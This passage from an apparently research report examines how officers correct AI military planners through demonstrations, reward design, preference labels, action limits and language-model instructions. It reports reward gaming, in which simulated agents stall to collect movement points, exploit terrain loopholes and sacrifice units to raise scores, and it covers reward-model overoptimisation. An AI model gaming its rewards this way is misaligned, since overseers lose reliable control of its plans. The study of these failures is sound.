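The advantage over human demonstrations does not show that intervening is a better way to teach. Participants won only 64 percent of the games they controlled themselves, while the corrected games also drew on the skill of a trained agent, and the comparison does not count that agent's training. But training on the corrected games worked better than training on the 500 games from a trained agent alone, so the human corrections probably helped. Islam and colleagues think the benefit came from the wider range of positions in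 the corrected games, although they did not test the effect of variety separately from the other differences.

Participants reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting than when controlling all the drones. Practice may account for some of the difference, because the correction round came second. A staff officer who has to understand a campaign plan before correcting it may not find the work any easier.

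The training formula gave the participants' choices considerable influence. The agent computes a score *Q*(*s*, *a*), its forecast of future reward after action *a*, and training adds the penalty

maxₐ [*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *m*(*a*)] − *Q*(*s*, *a*ₑ)

where *a*ₑ is the demonstrator's action and the margin *m*(*a*) is 0.8 for every other action and 0 for *a*ₑ. If the demonstrator's action scores 0.5 and the alternative scores 0.6, the penalty is 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the demonstrator's action above the alternative even when the rewards suggest that it is worse.

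### Combining examples with further learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, needs neither a reward function nor further questions to the expert. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) gives the objective as

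min over π, max over *D*: E_agent[log *D*(*s*, *a*)] + E_expert[log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))] − λ*H*(π)

where E is an average over state-action pairs and *D*(*s*, *a*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the agent. The last term encourages varied behaviour, with a strength set by λ. Developers run the agent in a simulator, update the discriminator, and then train the agent by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that look more like the expert's.

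Because GAIL compares the situations an agent reaches, as well as its actions, with the experts', it can discourage the loading mistake that splits the convoy. The discriminator would classify a split convoy as the agent's behavior rather than an expert's, and training would steer the agent away from it. But if enemy action splits the convoy, the agent still has no expert example of what to do.

GAIL trains an agent to copy experts' mistakes as well as their good decisions. Suppose experts crossed the strait unswept in 30 percent of similar cases and the agent does so in 10 percent. For this one decision, the ideal discriminator gives an unswept crossing a value of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 and a swept one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56. Training favours actions with lower values, so the agent makes more unswept crossings until its share also reaches about 30 percent. An officer who wants to prevent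 this has to change the set of demonstrations, because GAIL's objective has no term for marking a demonstration as wrong.

Advantage-weighted actor-critic, the method of *AWAC* (2020), does use rewards. One network, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each stored action is than the policy's usual choice in the same situation. This difference is the advantage *A*(*s*, *a*). The other network, the actor, is the policy, and training maximises

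Σ log π(*a* | *s*) × exp(*A*(*s*, *a*)/λ)

over the stored examples. This is the cloning formula with a weight on each example, and here λ controls how strongly the advantages count. Suppose the critic estimates an advantage of −10 points for an unswept crossing and +5 for waiting. With λ = 10, the weights are 0.37 and 1.65, so the expert's mistake has less than a quarter of the influence of the better example.

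The same weighting can weaken a sound correction. If the reward function undervalues a ship, the critic may score the officer's decision to wait as the worse choice and give it less weight. The officer would see the correction in the training data but little change in the agent's plans. To find out why, developers would have to check both that they had added the correction and how the critic had scored it.

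Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation learning does not normally aim to outperform the expert. Their method in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines expert records with reinforcement learning and relies less on the expert when the agent's own experience looks better. It needs only the sequence of situations the expert was in, and infers the missing actions. That could suit exercise logs that show where units moved but not the orders they received, although the method assumes that the records show the expert's situation in full.

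In the best case, the agent's total reward per run was 130 percent higher than that of a standard reinforcement learner without expert records. It could also outperform experts whose play was flawed. But these gains are in reward, so a planning agent could outscore its experts at Varra and still lose more ships than they would accept.

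## Correcting agents trained by rewards or preferences

A reinforcement learner has no examples to copy, so an officer can correct it only indirectly, through its reward, the simulator it trains in and the actions it can take. Developers must turn an objection such as "this plan never attacks" into a change to one of these and then retrain the agent. The officer may not know whether the change worked until training ends, which takes several hours for a small problem and perhaps weeks for a large one.

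### The AGAMOTTO squad attack

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype in which this went wrong. The task is at the lowest tactical level. A squad of about ten soldiers must destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a simulated copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. Neither side has vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The agent receives only its own coordinates and those of its objective. It trains at 50 times normal speed on a desktop computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000. Corbett allowed six hours to produce a usable result, roughly the time squads and platoons have to plan.

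The reward table expresses the mission, which the Army calls "attack to destroy", in points:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (episode ends) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (episode ends) | −5 |
| Each enemy killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
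| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Limit of 5,000 steps reached (episode ends) | 0 |

Corbett also mentions small penalties at every step to encourage speed, but the table lists no penalty for taking time or for running out of steps.

He trained a baseline agent and four variants, each with one change. The first had no curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The second adjusted its policy in smaller increments, the third learned from shorter stretches of experience, and the fourth received no points for individual kills and losses.

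| Variant | Average reward | Training time (minutes) | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller increments | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter stretches | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 211 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

All five runs met the six-hour limit, and none produced a usable attack. The variant with the highest average reward, 8.66, killed no enemy, while the only variant with any kills scored 2.04.

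Those two scores are not strictly comparable, because the second agent earned rewards from a shorter list. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) argues that there is no outside standard for comparing scores from different reward functions. Kills provide one here, although Corbett does not define a kill. It is probably one soldier, since an episode ends when either squad destroys the other, and 1.0 and 0.5 can't both be counts of whole squads. If so, the full reward table would have added 0.45 for the kill and subtracted 0.25 for the losses, raising the second agent's score only to 2.24. That would still be about a quarter of the highest score, even though this agent came closest to doing its job.

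### Why the highest score came without a kill

Corbett thinks the agents very likely converged too early on a local optimum, a policy that small changes only make worse, although a very different policy would do much better. The squad learns to walk towards the enemy, which raises its score, and training settles on this behaviour before the squad has learned to win a fight.

The reward table suggests a further explanation, which is that a squad can earn as much by walking as by winning a fight with losses. The arithmetic that follows is not Corbett's, and it assumes one decision for each of the 5,000 steps. A squad that moves closer on every decision earns 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points without fighting. A squad that destroys ten enemies without loss earns 10 × 0.45 + 5 = 9.5 points, plus 2 points for movement if it took 1,000 decisions to reach the enemy, for a total of 11.5. Each soldier lost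 subtracts half a point, so the same victory with three dead earns 10 points, no more than walking for the whole episode. An agent that has barely begun to learn also has little incentive to fight, because losing one soldier for each enemy destroyed gives a net reward of −0.05 points.

The squad can also exploit the movement rewards by stepping back and forth. Each pair of steps earns 0.002 − 0.0008 = 0.0012 points, or 3 points over the 2,500 pairs that fit in an episode. That is too little to explain the best score of 8.66. Without kills, that score requires at least 8.66/0.002 = 4,330 decisions that brought the squad closer, or 87 percent of the episode. A squad that approaches for that long and never fights may have started too far away to arrive in time, or it may have closed the distance in smaller and smaller steps, since the reward is the same for a centimetre as for a metre. *When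 LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

The comparison of 10 with 9.5 overstates the incentive to stall, because the agent maximises a discounted total. With Corbett's discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of 0.002-point rewards is worth only 0.002/(1 − 0.99) = 0.2 points. The 5-point bonus for destroying the enemy squad is worth 1.83 points when victory is 100 decisions away, so an agent that had learned how to win would gain by attacking from there. At 1,000 decisions the bonus is worth about 0.0002 points, a tenth of the reward for one step closer, so the agent has almost no incentive to fight at the start of a long approach.

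Both explanations could be right, because badly balanced rewards can create the local optimum in which an agent gets stuck. Training logs would help separate the two if they recorded the points earned from each row of the table, the distance to the enemy at each decision, every shot fired and how each episode ended. If the distance was still falling steadily at step 5,000, the squad would have needed more time or a closer start. Tiny steps at short range would suggest that the movement reward was at fault. If the squad fought early in training, lost soldiers and then kept away, the penalty for losses would be the likely cause. If it had never met the enemy, it could not have learned to attack under any balance of rewards. Developers could also start some episodes within sight of the enemy and see what the squad does.

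Only the variant without points for individual soldiers killed anyone. This is consistent with the idea that the penalty for losses discouraged contact, but Corbett gives a single figure per variant with no measure of spread, so the result may be due to chance.

Changing the reward cannot fix some faults. Soldiers in the simulator cannot enter buildings or take cover in them, and the agent receives no information about enemy fire, so no reward could teach it to shelter behind a wall. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to be enough and proposes adding the leader's plan as an example, through GAIL or AWAC. The leader would have little time to correct the agent in any case. Two baseline training runs take more than seven and a half hours, so within six hours only the fastest variant could be trained, inspected and retrained, with less than an hour left over.

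### Potential-based shaping

Without any movement reward, a squad that starts by wandering at random might never meet the enemy and would have nothing to learn from. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) argues for rewarding only a few important outcomes, because a long list of small rewards introduces unintended biases, but notes that the agent must still be able to reach those outcomes by exploring. It also says designers should justify and document each reward, which would give an officer a record to check.

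Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give hints along the route without changing which policy is best. Designers choose a potential Φ(*s*), a number that expresses how promising each situation is. When the agent moves from situation *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

For the squad, Φ could be −0.002 times the distance to the enemy in paces. Without discounting, each pace closer adds 0.002 to the reward and each pace back subtracts 0.002. Stepping forward and then back adds nothing overall, and creeping adds no more than marching the same distance, because only the change in distance matters.

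With the discount included, the extra rewards over an episode of *T* steps add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

since every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that in episodes of limited length, the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. The sum is then −Φ(*s*₀). A squad that starts 1,000 paces away gets 2 points of shaping whether it wins, dies or dawdles, so only the mission rewards can make one policy better than another. The guarantee also survives changes to the potential during training, so experts could revise their hints as they watched the agent learn.

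Ng and colleagues traced several known faults in reward design to extra rewards that lacked this form. In one case, an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles.

An expert who inspects the points for single steps may still find it strange that standing still or stepping back earns any. At 500 paces, a step closer earns about 0.012, standing still 0.010 and a step back 0.008. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each step around a loop can earn points, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

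*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) uses a simpler version with a simulated drone. The drone's reward is proportional to the change in its distance from the target, so flying away loses as much reward as flying the same distance closer gains. The formula leaves out the discount, so it lacks the exact guarantee, but the drone can gain almost no reward by flying back and forth.

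Shaping may not be enough to correct AGAMOTTO. The theorem concerns which policy is best, and an agent can still fail to learn that policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task with lava on the map. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 points of shaping, while a fatal step into the lava earns 0.5, because the potential jumps to zero when the episode ends. The shaping adds up to the same total over a whole episode either way, but an agent early in training encounters the large immediate reward first. Shaping also preserves mistakes in the mission rewards. If a 20-point penalty for losing a ship at Varra is too small, the best policy will keep losing ships, and good shaping will help the agent find that policy sooner.

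### Earlier military experiments with rewards

In an earlier RAND study, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained agents to plan missions against enemy air defences. The agents learned to coordinate strike aircraft with jammers and decoys. But reward functions could change behaviour drastically and often in ways that surprised the researchers, as AGAMOTTO's agent later surprised its designers. The researchers urged designers to take care that a reward captures risk and intent. The missions were tactical and highly simplified. A campaign has more objectives to balance, which probably makes surprises more likely.

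Planners may be the only people who recognise such a surprise. In another RAND study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) looked at routes for aircraft entering defended airspace. They warned that people unfamiliar with mission planning may overlook undesirable behaviour and so fail to write a suitable reward. The AI methods typically did worse than conventional optimisation, although they could respond faster to a threat that appeared in flight.

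The best-known early result came from the US Army Research Laboratory's "artificial commander". In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) trained agents on TigerClaw, a brigade-scale attack across a dry riverbed. They first built the scenario in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, replacing the game's units with military symbols. The agent earned 10 points when its force crossed the riverbed and lost 10 when it retreated, so it gained nothing by going back and forth. It also earned 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own. Over 100 test battles, it scored slightly higher than a human player did over ten, with fewer casualties.

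The team then used OpSim, a military simulator. The agent earned 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and lost 1 for losing a friendly one, and damage counted for half a point. Each step also subtracted 0.01 points for every kilometre between a unit and the goal. A unit that stayed 10 kilometres away for 100 steps would lose 10 points, as many as the agent earned for destroying ten enemy units. This reward therefore pushed the force to hurry, whereas AGAMOTTO's rewarded the squad for taking its time. After 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours, the agent lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4. A commander program that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4.

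These were strong results for 2021, but they come from one scenario, and an agent's score is weak evidence that its plan would work outside the simulator. In early experiments, the agent had sent armoured units across terrain meant to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues observed that such loopholes often go unnoticed until someone studies the trained policy. They also found that agents would sacrifice units if this raised the final score. They responded by penalising losses, but reported that the penalty was hard to balance against the other goals.

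An agent rewarded for kills and penalized for losses may learn to avoid combat altogether if the penalty is too large. Park, Logie and colleagues (2022) noted this risk in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, which continued the OpSim work. They made videos of the policy at four points in a two-week training run of about a million battles. At the start the units moved at random. By the second video the agent had learned to attack with helicopters, and by the third it was calling for artillery. The final policy sent tanks along a northern route to reach the enemy's artillery unseen, which the human plan had not done. Officers who watch such videos during training can object before the run ends. The team had not tried supply as a goal, but it would have to be one for a plan like the one for Varra.

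Luck can also mislead an agent. *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, a 2015 study from NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, points out that a well-judged missile shot may miss and a poor one may hit, and proposes rewarding the expected outcome of a shot instead. Similarly, if an unswept crossing has a 30 percent chance of success, the agent would receive 30 percent of the points for success each time, whatever happened to the ship. This depends on an accurate estimate of that chance.

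### Rewards learned from preference labels

Officers who find it hard to put a price on a ship may still be able to tell which of two plans is better. Developers can turn such preference labels into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians. It gives each plan a score *r* and assumes that the probability of an officer preferring plan A to plan B is

*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / [exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))]

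Training adjusts the scoring network to make the officers' labels as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning agent then uses the network's scores as its reward.

If officers prefer plan A to plan B 75 percent of the time, the gap between the scores is

*r*_A − *r*_B = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The gap is zero at 50 percent and about 2.2 at 90 percent. A team can also check the model's predictions. If A scores 1.1 higher than B and B scores 1.1 higher than C, officers should prefer A to C 90 percent of the time. If they do so only 60 percent of the time, they may be judging different pairs by different criteria, and no single score will fit all three results.

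Only gaps between scores affect the formula, which is why even a high learned score cannot show that a plan is viable.

The gap between two plans' scores reflects how consistently officers choose one over the other, which can differ from how much the choice matters. Suppose two plans for Varra are identical except that one delivers 50 tonnes more. If 95 percent of officers choose the larger delivery, the gap is 2.9. Two other plans differ in whether to risk a ship and its crew to meet the deadline, and officers split 60 to 40, so the gap is only 0.4. An agent trained on these scores would treat the 50 tonnes as the more important difference. The reasons recorded with each label, and a separate rating of the stakes, would help developers notice this.

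A learned reward is also harder to inspect. Anyone can read AGAMOTTO's table and do the sums, but a network encodes the value of a ship across thousands or millions of numbers. Officers can test the network by comparing its scores for pairs of plans that differ in one respect.

### Plans beyond the ones experts compared

The learned score is most reliable for plans like those in the comparisons, and reinforcement learning tends to move the agent away from such plans. Suppose officers compared plans for Varra that put between 5,000 and 8,000 tonnes ashore by day 10. When two plans differed by 1,000 tonnes, the officers preferred the larger delivery 75 percent of the time, so the network learned to add 1.1 points for each extra 1,000 tonnes. In all these plans the aircraft flew at a normal rate.

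The agent then finds a plan that delivers 12,000 tonnes by flying the aircraft day and night without maintenance, which its simulator allows. If the network extends the same trend, this plan scores 4.4 points more than one that delivers 8,000 tonnes, and the model predicts that 99 percent of officers would prefer it. Any officer who knew about aircraft would reject it because the crews would be exhausted and the engines unserviced. Nobody had labelled such a plan, because no planner had written one.

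Researchers call this overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the learned score lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so a fixed scoring model stood in for the human judge. The researchers trained other reward models on its choices, optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the fixed model. The true score rose at first and then fell while the learned score kept improving. Larger language models performed better overall, but the gap between their learned and true scores grew about as much as it did for smaller ones. The experiment shows how labels that guide an agent well at first can mislead it as optimisation continues. A planning team cannot use the result to predict where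 its own agent's true score will peak, because that depends on the labels, the agent and the task.

The team can look for the peak by asking officers to compare plans from the newest version of the agent with plans from earlier ones. When the learned score still rises but officers no longer prefer the newer plans, training has gone too far. The team can then add the officers' comparisons to the next round of training, as in DAgger, so that the network can learn from examples of overworked aircraft.

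Developers can also limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from its starting point, or make the reward more cautious. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a theoretical result in which a policy trained on the most likely reward can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour. For the 12,000-tonne plan, a pessimistic reward would use the low end of the scores that fit the labels, which would be very low because so few labels cover plans of that kind. However, the agent will also avoid some good plans because they are unfamiliar.

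### Hard limits on actions

An officer who never wants cargo ships in an unswept strait can ask for a penalty or for a limit that removes the action. With a penalty, the agent may still send the ships if the reward is large enough. Under the earlier reward of one point per 100 tonnes, sailing at once gains 45 points over waiting if the strait proves clear, because 4,500 more tonnes arrive by day 10. A penalty of 20 points for entering unswept water still leaves a gain of 25 points. A penalty of 50 would prevent the crossing in this case, but perhaps not for a larger convoy.

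With a hard limit, the software sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the others:

π′(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) / Σ_b π(*b* | *s*)

where the sum covers the permitted actions *b*. If the policy gives 0.6 to sailing, 0.3 to waiting and 0.1 to another route, forbidding the first raises waiting to 0.75 and the other route to 0.25. No reward, however large, can bring the forbidden action back. Park, Logie and colleagues used such a mask in OpSim to stop units from firing before they had adequately detected a target.

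AIhub's *designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) explains that penalties are a weak safeguard because designers struggle to foresee where an agent will meet a crucial action, and because deep networks make numerical guarantees difficult. The first problem also affects hard limits. For instance, a ban on entering unswept water would not have stopped the agent in the split-convoy example from sending the minesweepers home too early.

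A limit also depends on the software's record of the situation. If the database lists the strait as swept, the limit allows the ships to sail even if mines remain. An agent trained under a limit has no experience of the forbidden action, so nobody can predict what it would do if a later user switched the limit off.

A commander will sometimes want to weigh a risk against the mission. If the port is about to fall, sending one ship through doubtful water may be justified, and an absolute ban would keep the staff from seeing that option. Hard limits suit things that are impossible or that no gain could justify, such as loading 5,000 tonnes on ships that hold 4,500 or breaking the rules of engagement. Rewards suit the rest, provided that the penalty for a risk is based on the commander's own view of it.

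Developers can restrict an agent more broadly by giving it fewer decisions to make. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation on combat simulations, Black (2024) combined a learned agent that made the high-level choices with scripted agents that carried them out. Experts can read and correct the scripts, so they can fix a fault in how a unit moves without a new reward. Black reported that this combination improved performance and reliability, whereas initial tests of a larger hierarchy of learned agents showed no improvement.

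When the simulator is wrong, correcting it is better than penalizing or banning the behavior it wrongly allows. Developers could have penalized the artificial commander for driving tanks over impassable ground, but it could still have learned to take the shortcut when the reward outweighed the penalty. Making the ground impassable in the simulator removes the shortcut for every agent that trains there, including the simulated enemy.

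## Correcting planners built on language models

A typed sentence may be enough to correct a language-model planner. How long the correction lasts and which later plans it affects depend mainly on where the staff stores it.

### From mission statement to course of action

A language model writes a plan one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the input text *x* and the tokens already written, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole plan *y* is therefore

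*P*(*y* | *x*) = Π_t *P*(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_t₋₁)

This formula has no term for whether the plan would work. Experts influence the plan through *x* or through the weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities.

Ordinary software assembles *x*, typically from standing instructions, passages of doctrine, the commander's mission statement, a description of the terrain and a list of units with their coordinates. Some models also accept a picture of the map. The instructions specify a fixed output format so that another program can extract each unit's orders. If the planner has tools, the model can write a request such as "distance from the reserve to the battery". A separate program does the calculation and adds the answer to *x*, and the model continues.

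Without such tools, a plan can read well but violate numerical constraints. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a theatre-level wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked Donovan, a Scale AI product then running the language model GPT-4o, for an initial plan. The plan looked valid but didn't account for resource limits, and the players didn't notice until thirty minutes into the game. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is well behind current models, but theirs is one of the few published accounts from above the tactical level.

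### Five places to store one correction

Suppose the brigade at Varra holds one battalion in reserve, and an enemy battery across the strait can fire 30 km. On a grid marked in kilometres, with the battery at (0, 0), the planner puts the reserve at (18, 16), which is √(18² + 16²), or about 24 km, from the battery. An officer objects, "Keep the reserve out of artillery range."

| Where the correction is stored | How long it lasts | How far it generalises | Who can inspect it | What else it may disturb |
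|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Until the session ends or the software drops old text | This plan and its revisions | Anyone with the transcript | Later plans in the session, even after the officer withdraws it |
| Standing instructions | Until someone edits them | Every mission the agent plans | Anyone with access to the settings | Missions where the reserve has to stay close |
| Library of approved documents | Until someone replaces the document | Missions for which the search finds it | The staff who maintain the library | Every other agent that uses the library |
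| External rule checker | Until someone changes the code | Every plan that lists the reserve and the guns | Programmers directly, officers through test cases | Sound plans that accept the risk on purpose |
| The model's weights | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Hard to predict | Nobody directly | Potentially any other behaviour |

If an officer tells the planner in conversation to keep the reserve out of range, the model will probably move the reserve in its next draft, but it may put it back in range a few drafts later. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a rule at the start of a conversation and then made requests that tempted them to break it. Depending on the model, 62 to 100 percent of answers both followed the rule and completed the task. The average barely changed between the third turn and the twelfth. In 88.6 percent of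 the failures, the model could still restate the rule correctly when the researchers asked in a separate copy of the conversation. So even if the planner correctly states where the reserve must stay, the officer still has to check the plan.

Small models can get worse at following rules as a conversation goes on. In *StateWise* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters followed 89 percent of the current rules at the first turn and 65 percent at the eighth. Asking it to list the rules before each answer made the results worse, because its lists were almost always wrong. Small models matter for military planning because they can run without a network connection. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes MilChat, a military information assistant that runs offline on a model with 7 billion parameters.

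A planner can also keep following a correction after the officer withdraws it. If aircraft destroy the battery, for example, the officer may withdraw the correction to let the reserve move closer to the port. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) tested withdrawn rules in programming tasks. A model with 8 billion weights followed a withdrawn rule in about 1 percent of cases when the conversation contained two added rules, and in 40 percent when it contained eight. Stronger models did not follow withdrawn rules in these tests.

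An officer can correct a planner by adding a sentence to its standing instructions, the text that opens every session. The sentence will then also apply to missions the officer has never seen. For example, an instruction to keep the reserve away from artillery fire may be wrong for a mission in which the reserve has to accept that fire to arrive in time. Standing instructions are easy to read, but a person still has to check them, because a person may not have written them. In a staff experiment described in Small Wars Journal, one language model wrote the instructions for planning agents that ran on another.

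*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes its prototype's full instructions, so outsiders can check them. The instructions allow two commands, but their sample plan uses a third and labels an order for an aviation unit with an infantry unit's number. It is unclear whether these errors affected any plans, but a careful reader could have fixed them in minutes.

**The document library.** The officer could instead put the correction, with its reasons and exceptions, in a planning guide stored in the library. Before the model writes, a search program finds library passages that seem relevant and adds them to *x*. A planning agent described in Small Wars Journal (2026) worked from the same doctrinal and operational documents as a human staff. A library suits guidance that is too long for standing instructions, but the correction has no effect if the search misses it. The search could miss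 it if the guide uses the term "uncommitted forces" and the mission statement uses "the reserve". An older document may also contradict the correction.

**The rule checker.** A program can calculate the distance, compare 24 km with 30 km and return the plan with an error message. The planner might then move the reserve to (27, 18), which is 32.4 km from the battery. This is the most dependable place for a rule that reduces to a calculation, but the programmer needs more information than the officer's sentence contains. For example, if the battery can advance 5 km overnight, the new position may be unsafe by morning. The checker also passes any plan if the only guns that threaten it are missing from the checker's database.

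A checker can also help keep a planner from following withdrawn rules. Zhu's system keeps a ledger in which each rule has its own checking program and a record of whether it still applies. Before each task, the software writes new instructions containing only the rules in force. The system followed withdrawn rules 19 percentage points less often than one that checked the output and retried but had no ledger.

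**The weights.** Developers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on plans that keep the reserve out of range, or use preference training. One economical method, LoRA, leaves an original table of weights *W* unchanged and learns a small addition,

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are narrow tables. For a *W* with 4,096 rows and columns and a width of 16, the addition has 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in *W*. A small addition can still change behaviour widely. The model might learn to keep the reserve away from artillery, or to keep every unit far from the enemy, and no one can find the officer's sentence in the numbers to see which. If the department replaces the model, the correction goes with it. Corrections stored as text survive the change, though the staff has to test them again.

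An order that applies only to this mission therefore belongs in the conversation. A lasting rule about distance belongs in the checker, with a sentence in the standing instructions so that fewer drafts fail its check. Fine-tuning makes more sense for broad patterns of behavior that many examples can show than for a single objection.

### COA-GPT and its two sentences of feedback

The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT lets officers correct plans in conversation. The 2024 version used GPT-4 Turbo, and a variant also received a picture of the map. COA-GPT's "doctrine" consisted of a few sentences naming forms of manoeuvre and types of offensive and defensive task. The model had to command each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to engage a particular enemy unit. Software then passed these commands to StarCraft II.

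The test mission was TigerClaw, the river crossing from the artificial-commander experiments, fought here by a battalion task force. Sixteen friendly units faced 17 enemy units. One enemy aviation unit flew a set patrol, and the rest defended fixed positions. As in those experiments, each crossing or kill earned 10 points, and each retreat or loss subtracted 10. Goecks and Waytowich also counted casualties on both sides. They compared COA-GPT with ordinary reinforcement learners, with learners trained through a curriculum built from one human demonstration, and with a human expert who played 15 games.

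Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers simulated each plan ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so each version's 50 runs are closer to five independent results than to 50. Before feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than all the trained agents, and the version given a map image scored about the same as those agents. After feedback, the best version scored 3.4 percent below the human expert.

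COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the human and the trained agents could issue new orders throughout. COA-GPT's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote a plan in seconds while the curriculum-trained agent needed 112,000 simulated battles. That comparison leaves out the training of GPT-4 Turbo itself. A score based largely on kills and losses is also open to the objection that Gallitelli (2025), a critique of AI in military planning, raises about the American "body count" in Vietnam.

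The feedback rounds provide limited evidence about expert oversight because every plan received the same two instructions, whatever its faults. The first was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The second sent only the scout unit to the northern bridge and split all the other units except aviation into two groups to advance on the enemy's two artillery units. Together, the instructions gave tasks to all 16 units (two aviation, one scout and 13 others), leaving little open except how to divide the 13 between the two groups. The higher and steadier scores therefore show that the model could turn a human plan into valid commands, but not how well it would respond to an officer who had to find the fault first.

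The experiment could not have tested the correction about the reserve either. A unit could stay back only if the model ordered it to move to where it already stood, and no later order could bring it into the fight. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a study design closer to free review, although its planning tasks were not military. Each participant used two versions of a planning tool and chose how to correct the plans. One version also let them comment on selected parts of a plan and make larger changes to its structure.

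The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, an experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders could now show their intent by drawing on a shared map, and researchers could swap parts of the system without rebuilding it. Drawing may work better than text for a correction about the reserve, because an officer can shade the area the reserve must avoid.

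In that statement, published during the exercise, the laboratory promised improvements based on soldiers' feedback but gave no measurements. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* reports that more than 9,700 people attended and that assessors were collecting data for later analysis. As of autumn 2026, the Army does not appear to have published any results on how soldiers used COA-GPT, how often they corrected it or whether their plans improved.

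### IFPV: generating plans and fighting them

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a planner made up of three language-model agents with a simulated opponent. The Pathfinder proposes routes, the Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time, and the Planner writes timed actions for every aircraft. A rule-based checker then looks for violations of limits such as ammunition and sends any errors back for repair. The finished plan runs unchanged in a simulator while the opponent reacts to it.

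The tests are tactical, although the paper's title refers to operational planning. Bombers and fighters attack a defended command centre on a flat map, and each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. Against a simple opponent, the full planner succeeded in 86 percent of runs, compared with 72 percent when one model wrote the plan in a single step. Average losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33 on the paper's scale. Without the Pathfinder, the success rate was 65 percent, so dividing the work among agents did not help by itself. Huang and colleagues did not test a version without the rule checker, so its contribution is unknown.

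The stronger opponent uses a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to predict where aircraft will go. Its results show that changing a model's weights can improve it in some cases and worsen it in others. Ordinary fine-tuning made the opponent worse at stopping one plan, whose success rate rose from 62 to 90 percent, and better at stopping another, whose rate fell from 84 to 50 percent. Huang and colleagues think decoys may have misled the opponent. When they made the most important units count more in training, both plans succeeded 53 percent of the time.

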